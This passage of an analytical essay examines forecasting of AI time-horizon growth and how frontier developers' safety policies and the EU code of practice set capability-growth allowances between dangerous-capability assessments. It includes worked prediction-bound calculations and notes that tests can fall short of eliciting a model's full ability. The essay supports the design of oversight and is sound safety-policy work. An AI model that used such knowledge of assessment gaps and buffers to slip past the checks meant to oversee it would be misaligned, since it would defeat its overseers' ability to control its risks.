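If uncertainty measured in doublings follows a bell curve, Cotra's percentiles imply a 95th percentile of about 65 hours and about a 1% chance of a horizon of 100 hours or more. Within a month, the central guess had moved into the extreme tail of this distribution.

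A prediction interval based on recent models would have allowed for faster growth. The six-model line, fitted only to models already released in January, gives 40 hours for the end of 2026, with a 95% upper prediction bound of about 160. Most of the difference from Cotra's forecast comes from the slope, since the six models imply 2.7 doublings a year and Cotra started from a long-run pace of slightly less than two. A safety allowance based on the slower pace would have been centered on the wrong line, even if it used a prediction interval.

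The revised guess can't be judged until the end of December, and the result may be unclear even then. Cotra suspects that time horizons lose their meaning beyond a few weeks of work, because people can divide a month-long project into shorter tasks. An AI system that handles 80-hour tasks might then complete much longer projects with little further gain in ability. The horizon could rise sharply for that reason alone, and no interval calculated from shorter tasks would allow for it.

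### Shorter horizons inside companies

Most of these errors were underestimates, but company data suggest that forecasts based on METR's trend are far too high for everyday work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

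No prediction interval for the next model would cover a factor of 33. The six-model interval, for example, extends only a factor of about 6 either way at the end of 2026. But these gaps are between measures of different things, so they aren't forecast errors in the usual sense.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR explains that a two-hour task would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background, and that someone who knew the project might need much less time. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own paper on other ways the tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks punish mistakes.

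Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This conclusion is too strong if the gap between benchmark and workplace performance is stable, because the trend could still predict change even if its level were wrong. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for forecasters.

In OpenAI's data, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time grew nearly as fast as METR's trend, but the length they complete 80% of the time barely grew. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that from March to October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% time horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a factor of 2.6. METR's doubling time of 131 days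 would give a factor of about 3 over the same period. The 80% horizon from the same curves rose from 13 minutes to 16.

The difference arises because the October curve is shallower. Agents improved their odds more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which extends the 50% horizon but barely changes the 80% horizon. With only two points per curve, the 80% figures require a long extrapolation, from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. Still, the same agents can appear to keep pace with METR's trend or fall far behind it, depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

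The measured success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If researchers hand over harder work, the measured success rate rises more slowly than ability. METR's fixed task suite avoids that problem, but its tasks are less like real work.

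A forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict performance inside a company therefore needs two intervals, one for the next model and one for the conversion from METR's trend to company performance. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 are similar, but two companies at a single point in time are too few to show how much the conversion varies.

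## From an interval to a growth allowance

Since 2023, AI developers' safety policies have included allowances for capability growth between assessments. The early policies from Anthropic and Google gave specific numbers, but the current ones do not. None of the policies that gave a number showed a calculation behind it.

### Multiples and months in safety policies

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. The tests had to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the level that worried the company. This sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold gap between tests so that training could continue while staff ran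 them. A training run that took two months to reach the fourfold mark would take about one more month at the same rate to reach sixfold.

Anthropic tried to build the buffer into the pass marks. In its autonomy test, a model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic chose half to be cautious but did not show that a model at that mark was a factor of six short of danger. A year later, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal at the time but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

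In May 2024, Google chose similar numbers for the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google planned warning tests that a model would pass while it was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, away from a critical capability. This buffer was the same size as the interval between tests, so it left no room for a late or slow test.

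Both companies needed a calendar trigger because effective compute doesn't capture every kind of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the company had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements, so it used elapsed months instead. This version kept the fourfold trigger, lengthened the calendar trigger from three months to six, and replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement that staff informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next full assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

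The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for both changes. The three-month schedule had forced teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. The second reason is fair, but a number is still needed, because anyone who judges a model to be far enough below a threshold assumes some amount of improvement in the next one, whether or not they write it down.

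Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A regular report may describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so up to seven months can pass between the date one report covers and the publication of the next.

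Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has no fixed multiple. Google sets alert thresholds meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability before the next assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer. This is sensible, but Google needs some way to tell whether the buffer is still large enough.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin for capability gains after an assessment. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers of the most advanced models to this margin. It must also allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around safeguards. Developers describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office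 and, with some exceptions, update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any so far, and may give this estimate as a probability distribution.

The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin or an acceptable chance of exceeding it. A developer could comply with either a computed bound or a reasoned guess, although the clause on past accuracy favours methods with a checkable record.

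Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress, a ninefold increase in effective compute per year, allows a rough check on the old multiples. At that pace, models gain a factor of three in six months and need almost ten months to gain a factor of six, so a sixfold buffer looks comfortable. At twice the pace, they gain a factor of nine in six months and exceed the buffer. A fourfold compute trigger would still work, because it would require a test after less than four months. These calculations leave out the scatter of individual models around the trend.

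### Seven steps from past models to a multiple

A developer can derive an allowance from the record of past models as follows:

1. Choose a measure that matches the danger threshold, and use results from one version of the test.
2. Set the end date, which is the day the next assessment takes effect.
3. Count the new models expected by then, including those that staff will use internally.
4. Decide what chance of exceeding the bound is acceptable over the whole period, and divide it among the models.
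5. Choose the curve. If several are plausible, use the one with the highest bound.
6. Compute the upper prediction bound for the end date.
7. Divide the bound by the last assessed value. On a scale of points, such as the ECI, subtract instead.

The developer can keep its present safeguards if the bound is below the danger threshold. Otherwise it has to strengthen them now or bring the next assessment forward.

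A forecast that ends when the next assessment starts is too short, because the assessment doesn't protect anyone until staff have finished the tests, made a decision and put any new safeguards in place. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model meeting the trigger. If assessments are six months apart, the forecast could therefore need to cover seven months.

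The interval between assessments also needs a firm upper limit, because nobody can compute a bound for an open-ended period. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 policy, one participant objected to Anthropic's promise to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due and wanted it to commit to a full assessment at least every six months.

### Six months after Claude Opus 4.5

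Suppose a developer assessed Claude Opus 4.5 on its release date, 24 November 2025, and its next assessment takes effect six months later. The developer expects one new model, accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, and uses the log-linear fit to six models. METR put the last assessed value at 320 minutes.

The end date is 1.57 years after the average release date in the fit. The fitted line is at 9.61 on that date, which converts to 779 minutes, or 13 hours. The two terms under the square root are 1/n, which is 0.17, and the slope term, which is 0.43. The standard error is 0.66 × √0.60 = 0.51 doublings for the fitted mean and 0.66 × √1.60 = 0.83 doublings for a new model. Multiplying these standard errors by the one-sided t value of 2.13 gives the distances in the table.

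| Basis of the allowance | Doublings above the line | Level | Multiple of 320 minutes | Chance that the next model exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 0 | 13 hours | 2.4 | 50% |
| 95% confidence bound, one-sided | 1.09 | 28 hours | 5.2 | 13% |
| 95% prediction bound, one-sided | 1.77 | 44.5 hours | 8.3 | 5% |

If the danger threshold is 40 hours, a developer using the confidence bound would conclude that its present safeguards are good enough for another six months, but the prediction bound shows that they are not. The prediction bound after five months is 37 hours, so the developer could still keep the safeguards if it brought the assessment forward by a month.

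Later measurements partly test these allowances. Within five months, METR estimated the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least three times Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, so an allowance of 2.4 would have been too small. The estimate is consistent with both larger allowances, but METR's interval reached 55 hours, about ten times Opus 4.5's horizon, so even 8.3 may not have been enough.

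The multiple of 8.3 is specific to Claude Opus 4.5, which lies almost exactly on the line. A policy that applies one standing multiple to whichever model the developer assessed last needs a larger one, because that model might be below the line and the next one above it. If the two models are Δ years apart and neither was part of the fit, the standard error of the difference between them is

s·√(2 + Δ²/Sxx)

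The 2 represents the scatter of two models. For half a year this comes to 0.94 doublings, and 2.13 times that is 2.0. Adding 1.33 doublings of expected growth gives 3.34 doublings, or a factor of about 10. A developer can avoid the extra width by recomputing the bound in hours at each assessment and comparing it directly with the threshold.

### Three releases or a shorter interval

The next table keeps the same fit and, except where stated, the same 5% risk for the whole period.

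| Releases before the next assessment takes effect | 95% upper bound | Multiple of 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One, after three months | 27 hours | 5.0 |
| One, after six months | 44.5 hours | 8.3 |
| One, after seven months | 53 hours | 9.9 |
| Three, after two, four and six months | 62 hours | 11.5 |
| Three, all after six months | 82 hours | 15 |

For three releases on the same date, the calculation uses the Bonferroni multiplier of 3.19. Spreading the releases out lowers the bound because the earlier ones have had less time to improve. In the row for spread-out releases, the bound is the level at which the three models' separate chances of exceeding it add up to 5%, and the last model accounts for more than half of that total. Both bounds are somewhat too cautious, like the earlier Bonferroni bounds.

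A one-month delay in completing an assessment raises the multiple from 8.3 to 9.9. Two additional releases within the original six months raise it to 11.5 or more, so a developer that plans for one new model when three are coming makes a larger error than a developer that forgets to allow for testing time.

### Noise, other thresholds and outliers

A developer can easily count measurement noise twice, because the residuals behind the 8.3 multiple already include test error. If the developer replaces 320 minutes with the upper end of METR's interval, 729 minutes, and multiplies by 8.3, it gets 101 hours instead of 44.5. If a separate allowance already covers test noise, the growth allowance should use the bound on true capability. In this example, the two methods described earlier for separating noise from true scatter give bounds of about 33 and 42 hours, or multiples of 6 to 8.

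Two unrelated uncertainties combine to less than their sum, because they are unlikely to reach their extremes together. On the log scale, their squares add. Suppose a second source of error could raise the result by a factor of two, or one doubling. Combining it with the 1.77 doublings in the growth bound gives √(1.77² + 1²) = 2.03 doublings, which raises the multiple from 8.3 to 10. Adding the doublings directly would raise it to almost 17.

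The opposite mistake is to use the same margin to cover both weak testing and growth. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2024 policy, an Anthropic employee acknowledged that the company's tests had fallen significantly short of bringing out its models' full abilities, and considered the risk low because the models were still far from the thresholds. That may well have been true, but any part of that distance needed to cover weak testing can't also cover growth. Weak testing also errs toward underestimating ability, so a known shortfall has to be added in full. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 had probably performed better with its older test software than with the replacement. On the same tasks, o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new.

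A time-horizon multiple also doesn't carry over to biological or cyber thresholds. METR's tasks are mostly computing work, while Anthropic's first biological threshold concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a weapon. Abilities also grow at different rates, as Zhang and colleagues found for mathematics and general knowledge. Applying the multiple to a test score can also give an impossible result, since 8.3 times a score of 30% on a biology test is 249%.

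The better course is to fit a trend to scores on a test of the dangerous ability itself. If there are too few scores, a developer can forecast the time horizon and convert it, provided that it includes the scatter of the conversion. For instance, suppose the biology score rises by 0.5 logits (the log-odds scale used earlier for capped scores) for every doubling of the horizon, and models scatter around this relation by 0.6 logits. The standard error of the forecast is then

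√((0.5 × 0.83)² + 0.6²) = 0.73 logits

From a starting score of 30%, six months of expected growth adds 0.64 logits and the 95% bound adds another 1.56, which brings the score to 79%. The conversion contributes more of the variance than the time-horizon forecast does, so testing more models on biology would help more than collecting more time horizons.

A developer should refit the line after every frontier release, but an impressive new model doesn't necessarily change the allowance much. Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, was 0.7 doublings above its forecast but well below the 24-hour upper bound for its release date. Adding it to the fit raises the line's value for late May 2026 from 13 hours to 15. The upper bound hardly moves, because adding a seventh model also reduces the uncertainty.

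If Claude Opus 4.6 had instead been measured at 48 hours, twice its upper bound, refitting would have raised the bound for late May from 44.5 hours to 173 hours. Most of that increase would have come from the larger scatter, because the old line would no longer describe the models well. After a result above the upper bound, the developer should therefore suspend the allowance until it has checked the measurement and reconsidered the curve. This will sometimes be a false alarm, but a second such result within a few releases would be hard to attribute to chance. Discarding the outlier to restore the old allowance would remove the evidence that the allowance is too small.

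Some changes call for refitting the trend line even if no new model stands out. For example, after METR enlarged its task suite, a developer that tested new models on the new suite but kept the line fitted to the old one would have been comparing two different measures.

### Four views on setting the number

Supporters of a fixed round multiple can point out that it adjusts to the pace of progress when tied to effective compute. If compute and algorithms improve twice as fast, tests come twice as often, and nobody has to forecast a date. A fixed number is also easy for outsiders to check and hard for a company to shrink quietly when a product is due. But no one knows how often a fixed multiple will fail, and one tied to effective compute also misses much of the gain from later training.

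Once someone has a fitted trend, they can at least calculate the risk of using a round number. For one release six months after Claude Opus 4.5, a sixfold allowance in time horizon has about a 10% chance of being exceeded, and a tenfold allowance has a 3.5% chance. With three releases spread over the period, the chance of exceeding the tenfold allowance rises to as much as 6%. These probabilities don't apply to the old sixfold buffer, which was measured in effective compute. A developer can keep most of the simplicity of a fixed number by rounding up a computed bound, provided that they recalculate it when the trend changes.

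The case for a statistical bound is that it has a stated failure rate, so results from later models can show that it was wrong. It also lets people debate the data separately from how much risk to accept. Critics can reply that "8.3" suggests far more precision than six models allow. The 5% risk also holds only if the curve is right, and the quadratic curve fitted to the same models puts the bound near 250 hours, or 47 times the last value. A developer that wants a small allowance can also choose past models that produce one. Fixing the models, the curve and the accepted risk in advance prevents this selection but doesn't solve the other two problems.

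More frequent testing leaves less time for capabilities to grow between tests and means fewer untested releases in each interval. OpenAI has built a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower tests led by experts. The EU code similarly combines full assessments with lighter tests at set points in time or training.

Testing more often lowers the multiple by less if the developer also holds the yearly risk constant. Cutting the interval from six months to three lowers the multiple from 8.3 to 5.0 if the developer accepts a 5% risk in each interval. But the developer then takes that risk four times a year instead of twice, which raises the yearly risk from about 10% to 19%. Keeping the yearly risk at 10% means allowing only 2.5% per interval, which raises the multiple to 7.1. Even for a model that arrived the day after the assessment, the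 95% bound would be three times the last value, because testing more often doesn't reduce the scatter between models.

Thorough tests also take time, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. A developer that tested every model before anyone used it would not need to forecast the model's initial ability, but would still need an allowance for training in progress and for later gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Light tests between full assessments are probably most useful for detecting when the developer should stop relying on its forecast.

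Some would have experts set the growth allowance because the data are too sparse for a formula. Experts can use evidence that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or the particular tasks a model has begun to solve. Cotra used this kind of evidence for an upward revision in February 2026. But that revision replaced a forecast only a month old, and Greenblatt's forecasts have been too high at some times and too low at others.

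Thin data are a problem for experts too, since they learn from the same few releases. Those employed by a developer may also feel pressure to find that its next model is safe. Their judgement is easier to trust if they state it as a probability before the model is released and someone tracks their accuracy. They could start from the computed bound and raise it when they have evidence of faster progress, but lowering it should require stronger evidence and a published reason.
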